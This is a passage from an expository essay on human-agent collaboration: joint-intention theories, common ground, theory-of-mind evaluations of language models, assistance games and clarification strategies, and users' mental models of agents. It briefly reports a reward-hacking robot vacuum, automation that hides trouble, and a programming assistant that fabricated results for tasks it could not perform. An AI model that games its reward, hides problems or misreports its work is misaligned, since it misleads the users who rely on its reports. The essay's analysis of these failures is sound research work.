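Both theories are easiest to apply when the partners already know how to do the job. The SharedPlans theory of Barbara Grosz and Sarit Kraus also covers partners who do not. In a complete SharedPlan, the partners mutually believe that a set of steps, called a "recipe", would get the job done. For each step, somebody intends to carry it out and believes that she can, and the others intend that she succeed. This commits them to helping her where possible, but not to doing the step for her. Grosz and Kraus (1996) point out that collaborators often start without a complete recipe, so the theory also defines a partial SharedPlan, in which some steps are missing and the partners are committed to working them out.

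The theory also allows delegation. *Collaborative Plans for Group Activities* (Grosz and Kraus, 1993) presents an earlier version in which the partners can contract out some actions. The manager could contract out sending the cover, but then she would need another way to find out that the approval had not come.

### A list to test against

The theories overlap a good deal and together give six requirements. Meshing subplans and recipes both require a shared goal and a known division of work. All of the theories include mutual belief, which requires each partner to track what the other believes, including what the other believes about that partner. The duty to report comes from joint intention, and the need for revision comes from partial plans and from Bratman's point about responding to each other.

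| Each side needs | A test for the agent | A test for the person |
|---|---|---|
| **The goal and what counts as meeting it** | Show it two results, one that meets only the wording. Does it pick the right one? | Can she say which result she would send back? |
| **Who can do what, and who may decide what** | Can it name the things it has no access to or no permission for? | Can she name them without looking? |
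| **What the other currently believes about the task** | Can it say which recent events she has not heard about? | Can she say which of her decisions it has not seen? |
| **What the other believes about oneself** | Can it say what she wrongly expects of it? | Does she know which parts it expects her to check? |
| **A commitment to report trouble** | Block the goal halfway through. Does it tell her unprompted? | When she drops a goal, does she tell the agent? |
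| **A way to revise all of these** | Correct one fact. Do the later steps that depend on it change? | When it corrects her, does she change what she relies on it for? |

An agent that follows the literal request about the cover fails the test on reporting trouble, though it may do well on much of the rest. It knows where the file is, has permission to send it, and could probably say, if asked, that the manager has not seen the automatic reply. But because it has sent the cover as instructed, it sees no trouble to report, even though there is trouble with the manager's goal.

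An agent that infers the manager's intent does better on the first row. It works out that she needs approval by five and may try the photographer's studio. If nobody answers and the agent stops there, the manager is no better off, because she still takes its silence to mean that things are going well.

She could add the instruction "Tell me if anything goes wrong." A standing instruction like this works well for problems she can foresee, and it achieves part of what the theories describe with little effort. But whether an automatic reply counts as something going wrong depends on what she wants, what she already knows and what she has planned for the afternoon, so the agent needs the information in the other rows of the table to follow the instruction properly.

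### Seeing, predicting and redirecting a partner

Engineers reached similar requirements by studying people who work with automation, often in aviation and the military. *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) lists four conditions for joint activity. The partners must enter a "Basic Compact", a usually unspoken agreement to work together and repair misunderstandings, and they must be able to predict each other, redirect each other and maintain common ground. Anyone who intends to drop out of the Compact must signal it. For example, a driver rushing somebody to hospital may switch on her hazard lights to warn others that she will not drive as they expect.

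Reporting a failure after it has happened may be too late. Klein and colleagues describe an aircraft with ice on one wing. The automation compensates for the uneven lift without alerting the crew until it nears the limit of what it can correct. The pilots then have to take over suddenly, with little idea of what has been happening. An alarm at a fixed threshold does not fully solve this, because it tends to sound too early or too late. The crew needs the automation to show that it is nearing its limit while it can still correct the problem. An office agent can hide trouble in the same way, for example by working around a broken spreadsheet formula forty times without mentioning it.

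*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) organizes the design of human-robot work around three properties. Observability means each partner can see the relevant parts of the other's status and knowledge. Predictability means each can rely on the other's actions when planning its own. Directability means each can influence what the other does. Johnson (2016) proposes using these properties to work out what information people and robots need to share. For the catalogue cover, the manager would ask whether she can see the automatic reply, whether she can count on the agent to chase an answer, and whether she can instruct it to use last year's cover while she is in a meeting.

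Klein and colleagues note that an agent that adapts to its user may become harder to predict, and that the user may then be less willing to adapt to it. If the agent changes how it merges customer records every time it revises its model of the manager, she can no longer learn where it tends to make mistakes. It may be better for the agent to keep its methods consistent and adapt mainly what it reports and asks about.

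Observability can also reduce the modelling needed. If the manager can read the agent's outbox and inbox, the agent has less need to work out what she has missed, provided she looks. In an army exercise that Klein and colleagues observed, a critical event appeared on a large shared display, but the brigade commander still telephoned one of his staff because he could not tell whether the man had noticed it.

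### How many levels of knowledge are enough

The commander knew about the event but not whether his subordinate knew. If the subordinate had noticed it and said nothing, he might have wondered whether the commander knew he had noticed. Each question like this can raise another without end, so a designer has to decide how many of them an agent should track.

Suppose the printer moves Friday's deadline to Thursday and tells only the agent. The agent knows the new deadline and knows that the manager does not. Those two levels of knowledge are enough for the agent to work out that it should pass the news on.

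Now suppose the printer writes only to the manager. The agent can read her inbox, so it sees the message and sees that she has opened it. It knows the new deadline (the first level) and knows that she knows it (the second). But she has forgotten that it can read her mail. She assumes it is still working towards Friday, so she cancels her Wednesday evening and starts cleaning the list by hand. To prevent this, the agent has to represent a third level, that she does not know it has seen the new deadline. A one-line message would then be enough: "I've seen the new deadline and will finish by Wednesday night."

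Two levels are usually enough to decide whether to pass on a fact. A third matters when the other person's plans depend on what she expects her partner to do, because she bases that expectation on what she thinks her partner knows. Further levels can matter, but in office work they rarely change what anyone should do.

Common knowledge in the strict sense needs all of the levels. If $E\,p$ means that both partners know $p$, they have common knowledge of $p$ when

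$$E\,p \;\wedge\; E\,E\,p \;\wedge\; E\,E\,E\,p \;\wedge\; \dots$$

with no last term. Partners cannot get there by sending messages that might go astray. Until the manager answers the agent's email, the agent does not know that she has read it. Until the agent acknowledges her answer, she does not know that the answer arrived, and so on. Each message settles one level and leaves the next one open. The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses proved in 1990 that when delivery is not guaranteed, no number of messages is enough.

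Clark and Marshall (1981), in *Definite reference and mutual knowledge*, studied how speakers choose phrases such as "the cold asparagus". On the strict account of mutual knowledge, a speaker would have to check an infinitely long list of facts about what she and her listener know, yet in practice she picks the phrase within a few seconds. They called this the mutual knowledge paradox.

Clark and Marshall proposed that people look for a single piece of evidence that lets them assume all the levels without checking any of them. They called these shortcuts copresence heuristics. The evidence can be physical, as when the asparagus is on the table between two people who can see it and each other. In-Mind's *How on Earth Do People Understand Each Other in Everyday Conversation?* describes this version. The evidence can also be linguistic, as when someone has just mentioned the thing in a conversation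 both were following. Or it can come from belonging to the same community, as when two printers assume that both know what a proof is. In each case the speaker also assumes that her partner was paying attention and drew the usual conclusions.

Clark's chapter *Common Ground* (1996) distinguishes three ways of representing mutual knowledge and calls the best-known, an endless series of beliefs about each other's beliefs, psychologically impossible. *The simplicity of mutual knowledge* (2010) defends the endless version against the charge that it is psychologically implausible. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives a finite alternative, in which Ken and Maggy each believe that they are meeting at noon, and a second clause covers both people and their beliefs together, so nobody has to list the levels. For someone working with an agent, shortcuts for judging what is shared matter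 more than which theory is right, since the partners have to act on limited evidence either way.

The shortcuts are less safe with an agent, because the assumption about attention often fails. If two colleagues have gone through a forty-page brief together, each can reasonably treat page thirty as common ground. When the manager gives an agent the same brief, it may search for a few passages and never load page thirty. The agent makes the same mistake if it assumes that she has read all 900 words of its last report. Access to the same document is weaker evidence of common ground than having read it together, so when an important decision depends on page thirty, one of them should mention it explicitly.

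### How well language models do this

Psychologists often test theory of mind with false-belief stories, in which a character puts something in a box and leaves, somebody else moves it, and the person being tested must predict where the character will look. In *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024), Michal Kosinski found that GPT-4 solved 75 per cent of such tasks, about as many as six-year-old children. In 2023, Tomer Ullman showed that small changes, such as making the container transparent, could lead an older model to the wrong answer. *SimpleToM* (Gu and colleagues, 2024) found a gap that matters more for agents. Models could usually identify that a shopper did not know the crisps in a sealed tube were mouldy, but they often failed to predict that she would buy them. All of these models are now several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence about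 current ones. The distinction is still useful, because an agent can describe its partner's beliefs correctly and still fail to take them into account when it acts.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Humans' ALMANAC*, tested newer models on real collaboration between people. They recruited 25 pairs for the Map Task, in which a Guide has a map with a route on it and uses text chat to help a Follower draw the same route. The researchers interrupted each pair three times to ask what they were thinking. Afterwards, participants labelled each of their actions with how clear the team's goal was, what they thought their partner had understood, and why they had taken it, which produced 2,987 labelled actions. The researchers then had six language models predict the labels from the session history.

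The models were better at predicting the shared parts than the private ones. Among pairs whose Guide could watch the drawing being made, Claude 4.6 Sonnet correctly predicted 75 per cent of Followers' labels for the team's goal and 76 per cent for the partner's understanding, but only 56 per cent for the Followers' own reasoning. For Guides, the figures were 48, 51 and 27 per cent. Chen and colleagues explain the pattern by noting that goals and partners' intentions tend to come up in the conversation, while people often don't state their own reasons.

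Part of the pattern may come from how common some labels were. Participants chose among four options for the goal, five for the partner and six for their own reasoning. In the test sessions from this condition, the most common label made up roughly 57, 71 and 47 per cent of answers, respectively. Always guessing that label would have predicted Followers' views of their partner nearly as well as the model did, and Guides' views of their partner better than the model did. The comparison is rough because these percentages combine the two roles, but it makes the success on shared components look more modest.

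The weak results for Guides seem more important in practice, because a person who directs an agent is in the Guide's position. She knows the route and passes it on in pieces. Her beliefs are the ones the agent most needs to model, and in this study Guides' beliefs were the hardest to predict. Training may help. A small model that Chen and colleagues trained on the data reached 81 to 88 per cent on Followers' views of the goal, but it did no better than the other models on Guides, and a larger model with the same training did worse. None of the models took part in the task, so they could not ask questions when unsure, as a real partner would.

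In the same dataset, pairs in which the Guide could see the Follower's drawing reported more alignment, but their final routes were no more accurate. They scored 0.65, against 0.67 for pairs without that view, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

*Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested an agent as a partner in a game based on Overcooked. A person and an agent running on GPT-4o mini each controlled a cook in a cramped kitchen, making burgers to order against the clock. Each person played three games in which the agent had a theory-of-mind module and three in which it didn't. The module periodically wrote a short summary of the player's habits, such as a tendency to start with the most urgent order, and used it to adjust the agent's play. The researchers also divided the players into four groups by who could send messages. Of 80 people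 recruited, 68 provided usable data. The table gives the average of each player's best score.

| Who could send messages | Without the module | With the module |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 164 | 165 |
| Only the agent | 169 | 170 |
| Only the person | 176 | 169 |
| Neither | 177 | 181 |

The module made no significant difference to the scores, but it made people feel slightly better understood, by about a third of the typical spread in ratings (Cohen's d = 0.336). Most players noticed a difference between the two versions but could not accurately identify which one understood people better.

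Scores were lowest with two-way messaging and highest with no messaging. Sending a message was demanding because players had to click one of 11 ready-made messages with the mouse while steering with the keyboard. Most players who could send messages averaged fewer than one per game. Instead, they watched what the agent did, and took it as a sign of understanding when it picked up a job they were not already doing. Some players who received messages complained that the agent's messages did not match its actions.

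Modelling a partner may still be useful. Both players could see the whole kitchen, every order and whatever the other was carrying, so neither knew much that the other did not. The module also dealt mostly with the player's habits, and nothing in the kitchen resembled the manager's mistaken belief that the agent could see the telephone opt-outs. It is also unclear how good the module was. With a scripted partner, the agent averaged 136 points with the module and 115.5 without it. Zhang and colleagues treat this difference as conclusive, but each average comes from only ten games with widely varying scores. The difference of 20.5 points has a standard error of about 12.5, so it could easily be chance.

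If an agent can make people feel understood without improving the work, the manager cannot tell from that feeling whether the agent has understood her.

### Can an agent be committed to anything?

Some philosophers would object that an agent cannot meet the requirement to report trouble, because that requires a commitment. Bratman (2008) discusses a view he associates with Margaret Gilbert, on which people who act together owe it to each other to play their parts and may hold each other to account. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on shared intentionality says that a joint commitment entitles each partner to rebuke the other for failing to play their role. The manager can rebuke her agent, but it has no standing to lose and probably nothing it could owe her. Klein and colleagues wrote in 2004 that no automation in existence or on the horizon could enter fully into the kind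 of Compact people make, though they thought restricted versions might be possible, with the agent as a partner in the way a young child or a novice can be. Some of their reasons, such as literal-minded interpretation of language, have weakened since, but the one about obligation has not.

The functional reply is that the manager needs only an agent that reliably tells her when the approval falls through, so that she can go to her meetings without checking on the photographer. The formal theories mostly use "commitment" in this functional sense. For Cohen and Levesque, it is a goal that persists until certain conditions are met, and a program can have one. Grosz and Hunsberger, in *The Dynamics of Intention in Collaborative Activity*, likewise write about planning by agents with limited resources, "whether people or artificial systems". The agent's side of the agreement, like its "understanding",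 can then be defined by how it behaves.

I think the reply works for the job of coordinating, but it leaves two things out.

 

A person who is obliged to keep someone informed will usually recognise an unusual event as worth reporting, even if nobody mentioned that kind of event beforehand. An agent's record of reporting problems is a reason to trust it only in situations like those in the record. The reply also doesn't settle who is responsible when the agent fails to report something. If the agent stays silent and the catalogue goes out late, the firm will hold the manager responsible, and perhaps the agent's developer, so the obligation Gilbert describes still exists but falls on people rather than on the agent.

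The manager can at least estimate how reliable the agent is by deliberately blocking the goal in harmless jobs and counting how often it tells her. Even if it tells her in ten trials out of ten, the true rate of silent failure could be as high as 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. She would need about 60 trials without a failure to bring that limit below 5 per cent. If her record is shorter than that and a printer is waiting, she would be wise to check on the photographer's approval between meetings.

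## How an agent infers what the person wants

An agent can report trouble with a goal only if it has a fair idea of what the goal is. People rarely state their goals in full, so the agent has to infer them from what people say and do. The most fully developed mathematical treatment of this inference is the assistance game, a formal model in which a person and an agent share one reward function that only the person knows. The model also includes a rule for when the agent should stop inferring and ask.

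### The assistance game

In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues set out the standard account of how an agent infers what a person wants. Reinforcement learning looks for the behavior that earns the most reward. Inverse reinforcement learning uses a person's behavior to infer the reward she seems to be pursuing, and it normally assumes that she acts as if nobody were learning from her. The cooperative version drops that assumption and treats her and the agent as players in a shared game, so she can act in ways that help the agent learn.

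| Element | Symbol | In the customer-list job |
|---|---|---|
| State | $s$ | The spreadsheet and the conversation so far |
| The person's actions | $a^H$ | Requests, answers, her own edits |
| The agent's actions | $a^R$ | Merging, deleting, asking |
| Transition rule | $T$ | How each action changes the spreadsheet |
| Reward parameter | $\theta$ | Which list she wants; only she knows |
| Shared reward | $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$ | What the result is worth to her, less the trouble of getting it |
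| Starting distribution | $P_0$ | What people who make such requests usually want |
| Discount factor | $\gamma$ | How much less a later reward counts |

Both players try to maximise the same expected total,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\right].$$

An agent can share a person's reward without taking on that person's tastes. If it learns that the manager wants coffee in the morning, its job is to get her some, not to want coffee itself.

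An agent that maximises an instruction as given has no $\theta$ to learn, because it treats the wording as the reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues repeat a textbook example of a robot vacuum cleaner rewarded for cleaning up dirt. Its best policy is to dump the dirt and clean it up again. In an assistance game, the stated reward is only evidence about the true one. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes inverse reward design, a later method built on this idea, which infers the true reward from the one a designer wrote and the problem she wrote it for.

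The agent holds a belief $b(\theta)$, a probability for each thing the person might want. When she says or does something, it updates that belief by Bayes' rule:

$$b'(\theta) \propto P(a^H \mid s, \theta)\; b(\theta).$$

The first factor, the agent's model of the person, is the probability that someone with goal $\theta$ would say or do this. Most of the difficulty is in estimating this probability accurately.

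Because the reward is shared, the person has a reason to teach. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example in which the person values a paperclip at $\theta$ and a staple at $1-\theta$. She makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If $\theta$ is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 to her, and one of each is worth 1.00. But if she makes two staples, the robot will make 90 more, worth 45.9, whereas if she makes one of each, it will make 50 of each, worth 50. She therefore does better to make one of each, giving up 0.02 now to gain 4.1 later.

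### The customer list, worked through

Suppose the manager's request to clean up the customer list could mean either merging duplicates (reading A) or merging duplicates and deleting lapsed customers (reading B). Based on past requests, the agent gives A a probability of 0.9. The payoffs below are invented, and a perfect result counts as 10.

| | She meant A | She meant B |
|---|---|---|
| **Do A** | 10 | 4 |
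| **Do B** | −40 | 10 |
| **Ask, then do what she meant** | 9 | 9 |

If she meant B, merging alone leaves the job half done. If she meant A, deleting people loses customers she wanted to keep. Asking costs one unit of her time. An agent that ignores her choice of words would compare

$$\text{do A} = 0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 4 = 9.4, \qquad \text{do B} = 0.9 \times (-40) + 0.1 \times 10 = -35, \qquad \text{ask} = 9,$$

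and merge the duplicates without asking.

Her words carry information, though. Suppose people who want A say "clean up" with probability 0.2, because they more often mention duplicates, while people who want B say it with probability 0.8. Then

$$P(A \mid \text{``clean up''}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.2}{0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 0.8} = \frac{0.18}{0.26} \approx 0.69.$$

Doing A is now worth about $0.69 \times 10 + 0.31 \times 4 \approx 8.2$. Asking is still worth 9, so the agent asks, even though A remains more than twice as likely as B.

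Let $q$ be the probability that she meant A, given what she said. Doing A is worth $10q + 4(1-q) = 4 + 6q$ on average, and asking is worth 9, so asking is better when $q$ is below $5/6$. Merging when she meant B loses 6 compared with a perfect result, while asking loses only 1, so a question is worth asking if the chance of that mistake exceeds one in six.

Deleting has a much stricter threshold. Doing B is worth $10 - 50q$, which beats asking only when $q$ is below 0.02. Starting from $q = 0.9$, the agent would begin to ask if her wording were 1.8 times as likely from someone who wanted B as from someone who wanted A. It would delete without asking only if the wording were 441 times as likely. This caution follows from the −40, so the agent needs no separate rule about deletions.

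Uncertainty about the reward parameter $\theta$ gives an agent a reason to ask the person what they want, since an agent that was certain of its reward would act the same way whatever the answer. In the related off-switch game, this uncertainty also gives the agent a reason to let a person turn it off.

### Words chosen to teach the agent

So far, the manager has chosen her words without considering how the agent will interpret them. If she knows that it infers what she wants from her words, she may choose them more carefully. Researchers call such a person pedagogic. A pragmatic agent interprets her words on the assumption that she is pedagogic, while a literal agent assumes that she isn't.

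Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, worked out how a pragmatic agent should update its belief. They model the person as noisily rational, choosing an action with probability

$$P(a^H \mid s, b, \theta) \propto e^{\beta Q(s, b, a^H; \theta)}.$$

Here $Q$ is the best result the team can expect after that action, and a higher $\beta$ means fewer mistakes. The full version also includes the agent's current action. The formula is circular because $Q$ depends on how the agent will interpret the action, and that interpretation depends on the formula. The solution is a pair of strategies, one for each player, that are consistent with each other.

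The test used a simulated kitchen, where the person wants soup but the robot believes she wants salad. When she waits instead of adding spinach, a pragmatic robot infers that she wants soup, because she would have added the spinach if she wanted salad. A literal robot sees the same actions but never infers this. With four possible recipes and $\beta = 5$, the pragmatic pair cooked the right meal 97 per cent of the time, against 46 per cent for the literal pair. At $\beta = 1$, where the person makes many mistakes, the figures were 29 and 24 per cent. The simulated person followed the same model that the pragmatic robot assumed, so the experiment did not test what happens when that model is wrong.

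In the customer list example, suppose that people use only two phrases, "clean up" and "fix the duplicates", and that those who give no thought to the agent use them at the rates above. A pedagogic person says "clean up" only when she means B. The table shows the average payoff for each combination.

| | She chooses words without thinking of the agent | She chooses words to teach it |
|---|---|---|
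| **Literal agent** | 9.62 | 9.90 |
| **Pragmatic agent** | 0.88 | 10.00 |

If the pragmatic agent is right to assume that the person is teaching, it does not have to ask what she means. But if she says "clean up" and wants only a merge, that assumption leads it to delete her customer records. An agent that is unsure whether she is teaching should delete without asking only if it puts the probability that she is at about 99 per cent or higher.

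Milli and Dragan proved in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) that the four combinations rank in this order, with ties possible, in any game where the players share a payoff. They assume only that the agent responds as well as possible to the kind of person it assumes it is working with, and that a person who teaches a literal agent does no worse than one who doesn't. So a pragmatic agent with a literal person never does better than a literal agent with a pedagogic person.

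They then used data from 60 people who had moved through small grids in which each of three tile colors was either safe or costly. Some participants earned points only for their own moves, while others also earned what a second person scored after watching them. A simulated robot had to infer from the moves which colors were safe. As the proof suggests, the pragmatic robot did badly with people who were not teaching. More surprisingly, it did no better than the literal robot with people who were teaching. The teaching model was the better description of only 70 per cent of those people. Simulating the other 30 per cent as literal lowered the pragmatic robot's accuracy to 90 per cent, which accounts for only part of the gap, so people evidently departed from the model in other ways too.

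In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) use a block-building game to argue for pragmatic agents. Two blocks are already stacked, and the person and the robot each add one. One target shape needs both new blocks at the side, and the other needs one at the side and one on top. Suppose the person wants the first shape, but the robot thinks there is only a 20 per cent chance that she does. She puts her block at the side. A literal robot reasons that someone who wanted the second shape might have done the same, so its belief in the first rises only to 33 per cent, and it puts its own block on top. She had no better move, because starting on top would have spoiled the shape she wants. A pragmatic robot takes the side block as a sign of the first shape, because someone who wanted the second could have started on top without spoiling it.

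Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this works from any starting belief in games where every goal has its own free signal and both players are close to perfectly rational. They also argue that a pragmatic robot gives the person more control even if it has misjudged her. That seems right only if she knows the signal. If a person who wants the second shape places her first block at random, the pragmatic robot in this example builds the wrong shape 40 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for the literal one. However, she can learn the pragmatic robot's signal, while the literal robot has no signal to learn. The experiment had no human participants, so it doesn't show how easily people would learn the signal.

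### Reading an instruction as part of a plan

An agent can get much of the benefit of context without guessing whether the person is teaching. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the person has a plan for herself and the agent, and mentions only a few important steps of it. In the paper's example, a person in a maze with locked doors and several red keys says, "Can you pass me the red key?" The agent works out a joint plan for each goal she might have. It then checks how well each plan fits her movements so far, and uses a language model to estimate how likely someone with that plan would be to say this sentence. The agent fetches the key that it expects will save the most effort in reaching her goal, even if it is still unsure what the goal is.

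The agent has to leave its own actions out of the evidence about the person's goal. If it has stood still so far and treats that as part of her plan, it might conclude that she chose a goal she didn't need help with. An office agent could make the same mistake if it has never opened the support system and takes that as a sign that the telephone opt-outs don't matter.

In the maze and in a simulated household, this method inferred goals more accurately and helped more efficiently than GPT-4V, a language model that could also read images, and than systems that used only actions or only the literal instruction. Its judgements were close to those of human raters. But the researchers gave it a short list of possible goals (4 gems in the maze and 6 to 12 tasks in the household), so it could check every one.

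### From a few goals to very many

Real requests can have far more than a dozen possible goals, which makes exact solutions impractical. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that an assistance game reduces to a partially observable Markov decision process, a problem with a single decision-maker who cannot see everything relevant. This helps a lot because the agent can summarise the whole history in its current belief about $\theta$. But the computation needed to solve such a problem exactly can still grow extremely fast with its size. For years, researchers used assistance games only on toy problems.

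*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that helps a person build a house in a version of Minecraft, on a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 positions with ten types of block. The builder sees a blueprint but the agent doesn't, so the agent has to infer the goal from more than $10^{400}$ possibilities. Each correct placement or removal earns one point, and each wrong one loses a point.

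A standard reinforcement-learning method, PPO, barely helped. Even its best version built only 7 per cent of the house when working with a simulated builder. The researchers think the reward signal was too noisy, because it also depended on the builder's moves and the agent's sensible guesses often turned out wrong. Early in training, the agent learned most clearly that placing blocks tended to lose points, so it learned to do almost nothing.

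AssistanceZero predicts the goal separately from deciding what to do. A single neural network estimates which block belongs at each position and what the builder will do next, and a search uses those estimates to compare possible moves. With the same simulated builder, AssistanceZero built 27 per cent of the house and cut the builder's own placements and removals from 200 to 158. Laidlaw and colleagues then used a more realistic simulated builder to compare AssistanceZero with assistants trained more like today's language models.

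| Assistant | House completed | Builder's actions | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts the builder's next move | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Also imitates an expert helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

In tests with real people, participants took significantly fewer actions when building with AssistanceZero than when building alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the assistant that imitated an expert and 4.0 for a human expert. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. For example, if it had built a wall too high and the builder broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

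The comparison somewhat favors AssistanceZero. The imitating assistant learned its expert behavior from only nine recorded sessions, and the researchers did not test an assistant that had the full training on human ratings that language models usually get. But the experiment shows that an agent can help in an assistance game far too large to solve exactly.

The Minecraft assistant could not talk, but *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies the same framework to language-model agents that can ask questions. Its method, REVOIR, roughly follows the customer-list calculation, using a language model to estimate the numbers. The model lists several things the user might mean and scores how well each fits the conversation. It then simulates the user's answer to a possible question, estimates how much better the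 agent could act after hearing it, and subtracts a penalty for asking. The agent asks only if the result is better than acting now.

REVOIR values information only when it is useful. An agent that tries to minimise its uncertainty may ask the manager how she likes her columns ordered, even if she can rearrange them with one click. On ambiguous factual questions, methods of that kind were nearly as accurate as REVOIR but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many clarifying questions with GPT-5.4-mini. In a simulated cooking task with hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of the preferences. A model trained specifically to ask questions satisfied 44 per cent and asked about five times as many questions.

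It also accounts for the user's chance to correct the agent afterwards. Suppose the manager can look at the merged list and reply, "Drop the lapsed ones too," and having to do so lowers the value of the result to her by 2. Merging first is then worth 10 if she meant A and 8 if she meant B, or about 9.4 on average, which is better than asking. She would have to answer a question every time, but she has to make a correction only when the agent has guessed wrong. This works because she can still have customers deleted after a merge, whereas a correction might come too late if the agent started by deleting them.

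When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let simulated users correct answers, REVOIR was the only method tested that reduced the total number of questions and corrections. Having a model reason for longer was not a substitute. At its higher reasoning settings, GPT-5.4-mini asked for very little clarification, apparently because it used the extra reasoning to compose an answer.

REVOIR looks only one question ahead. If the agent needs two facts before it can safely delete a customer, and neither fact alone would change its decision, REVOIR assigns no value to asking for either. Language models simulated the users, though human judges agreed with the simulator on whether to accept an answer in 72 of 89 cases.

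### When the agent's model of people is wrong

All of these methods assume something about how people pursue their goals, and a wrong assumption can be worse than none. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of how people build a house in Minecraft. After ten minutes, real people had finished 80 per cent of the house, while models that assumed nearly perfect play had finished almost all of it. A model that imitated recorded players predicted individual moves best but had finished only 41 per cent, probably because its small errors added up. Models that combined imitation with planning predicted moves slightly less well but had finished a realistic 75 per cent, and they also seemed to train the best assistants.

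The best predictor of people was not the best basis for helping them, and Milli and Dragan had shown why this can happen. A model can score well by predicting details that reveal little about the goal, and still be poor at predicting the few choices that separate one goal from another. An agent might predict the manager's greetings, typing errors and working hours very well without learning anything about whether she wants lapsed customers deleted.

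More realistic models of users may help agents infer what people want. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) describes training a language model on real conversations to play the user's side, given a general statement of what the user wants. It also notes that users typically leave without giving explicit feedback. An agent that treats the end of a conversation as approval will sometimes wrongly conclude that it satisfied a user who had given up.

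The agent also has to know how unsure it is. Ali, Sieker and colleagues (2026), in *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty*, told three models that handle images and text to ask for clarification when they were uncertain which object a speaker meant. Even in this simple task, the models often failed to recognise their uncertainty or to turn it into a suitable request. It is easier to give the agent a measure of how much a question burdens the person, because the person can state it. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) reports training models to guess, ask or hedge according to numerical penalties they receive.

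In the customer-list example, the agent estimated that "clean up" was four times as likely from someone who wanted deletions, and it would still have asked if the true ratio were two. The pragmatic agent got into trouble because it treated one reading as impossible. An agent that always leaves some probability for people behaving in ways its model doesn't expect will need very strong evidence before it does anything drastic, which may limit the damage when its model is wrong.

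### When the person does not know the reward

The definition of an assistance game assumes that the person's goal, $\theta$, stays fixed and that the person knows it. In the Minecraft study, for example, the person had a blueprint. But Jo and colleagues argue that real users' goals are often still forming.

In the worked example, asking was worth 9 only on the assumption that her answer was always right. If one time in twenty she gives an answer she later regrets, then even after she says yes to deleting, there is about a one in ten chance that she will wish she hadn't. The value of asking falls to about 7.2, and the agent would do better to merge the duplicates and leave the lapsed customers alone.

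Past behavior is similarly weak evidence because, as Chen, Tielman and colleagues (2023) observe in *AI Alignment Dialogues*, what people do now may not be what they would like to do. This matters most for agents that help people change, for instance by exercising more. Someone who skips every session may want a different schedule rather than fewer reminders. Chen and colleagues propose that the person and the agent talk about goals and values directly, so that the person can correct the agent's picture of her. This helps with wishes she can put into words, but not with a preference she hasn't formed yet.

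Another approach is to avoid inferring the goal. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) describes a coding assistant that writes only the text a language model can easily predict, then hands control back to the programmer. She makes the design decisions herself without having to write the routine parts. But predictable steps can still do harm. Removing rows with missing fields is routine in data cleaning, but it would have deleted the furniture firm's postal customers from the data.

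The mathematics could also allow for a person who is still learning what she wants, by letting $\theta$ stand for what the manager would want after seeing the alternatives. Neither player could observe $\theta$ directly, so this would no longer be an assistance game as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues defined it. The agent would value actions that help the manager make up her mind. It might merge the duplicates, put the lapsed customers on a separate sheet and show her how many there are with a three-year cutoff and with a five-year cutoff.

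## How people learn what an agent can and will do

A person has to work out what an agent will do while the agent works out what the person wants. Johnson and colleagues made predictability one of their three design properties, but a predictable agent helps only people who have learned what to expect from it.

For Friday's mailing, the manager needs to know where the agent tends to go wrong, so she can check the merged households and skip the postcodes. She needs to know what it has seen, because it may have searched a long brief without reading all of it. She also needs to predict what it will do without being asked, such as writing to the printer, and when it will stop. If a file is missing, for example, it might ask her for it, carry on without it, or keep looking all night.

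People often get even the basic facts about an AI system wrong. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues, 2025) examined logs from a chat service that could not open web pages, run code or remember earlier conversations. In 450 of 11,429 conversations about Python, a user asked for something the assistant could not do. Some users, for example, pasted in a web address and told it to use the page. The assistant explicitly refused in only a minority of these cases. In others it made up a result as if it had done what the user asked, which could easily have confirmed the user's mistake.

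The logs don't show what people believed, and some users may just have been testing the system. They also date from 2023 and 2024, and many current assistants can do these things. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the same belief can be true or false depending on the version and the subscription. For example, when OpenAI gave GPT-4 the ability to run Python in 2023, the feature was at first an option for paying users.

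Underestimating an agent can do just as much harm. *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez, Yun and colleagues, 2027), a proposal for a 2027 workshop, gives the example of .gitignore, a file in which programmers list other files they want to keep out of a project's shared history. A programmer who assumes that a coding agent can't read the listed files may accidentally send confidential data to an outside company.

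### Finding where the errors are

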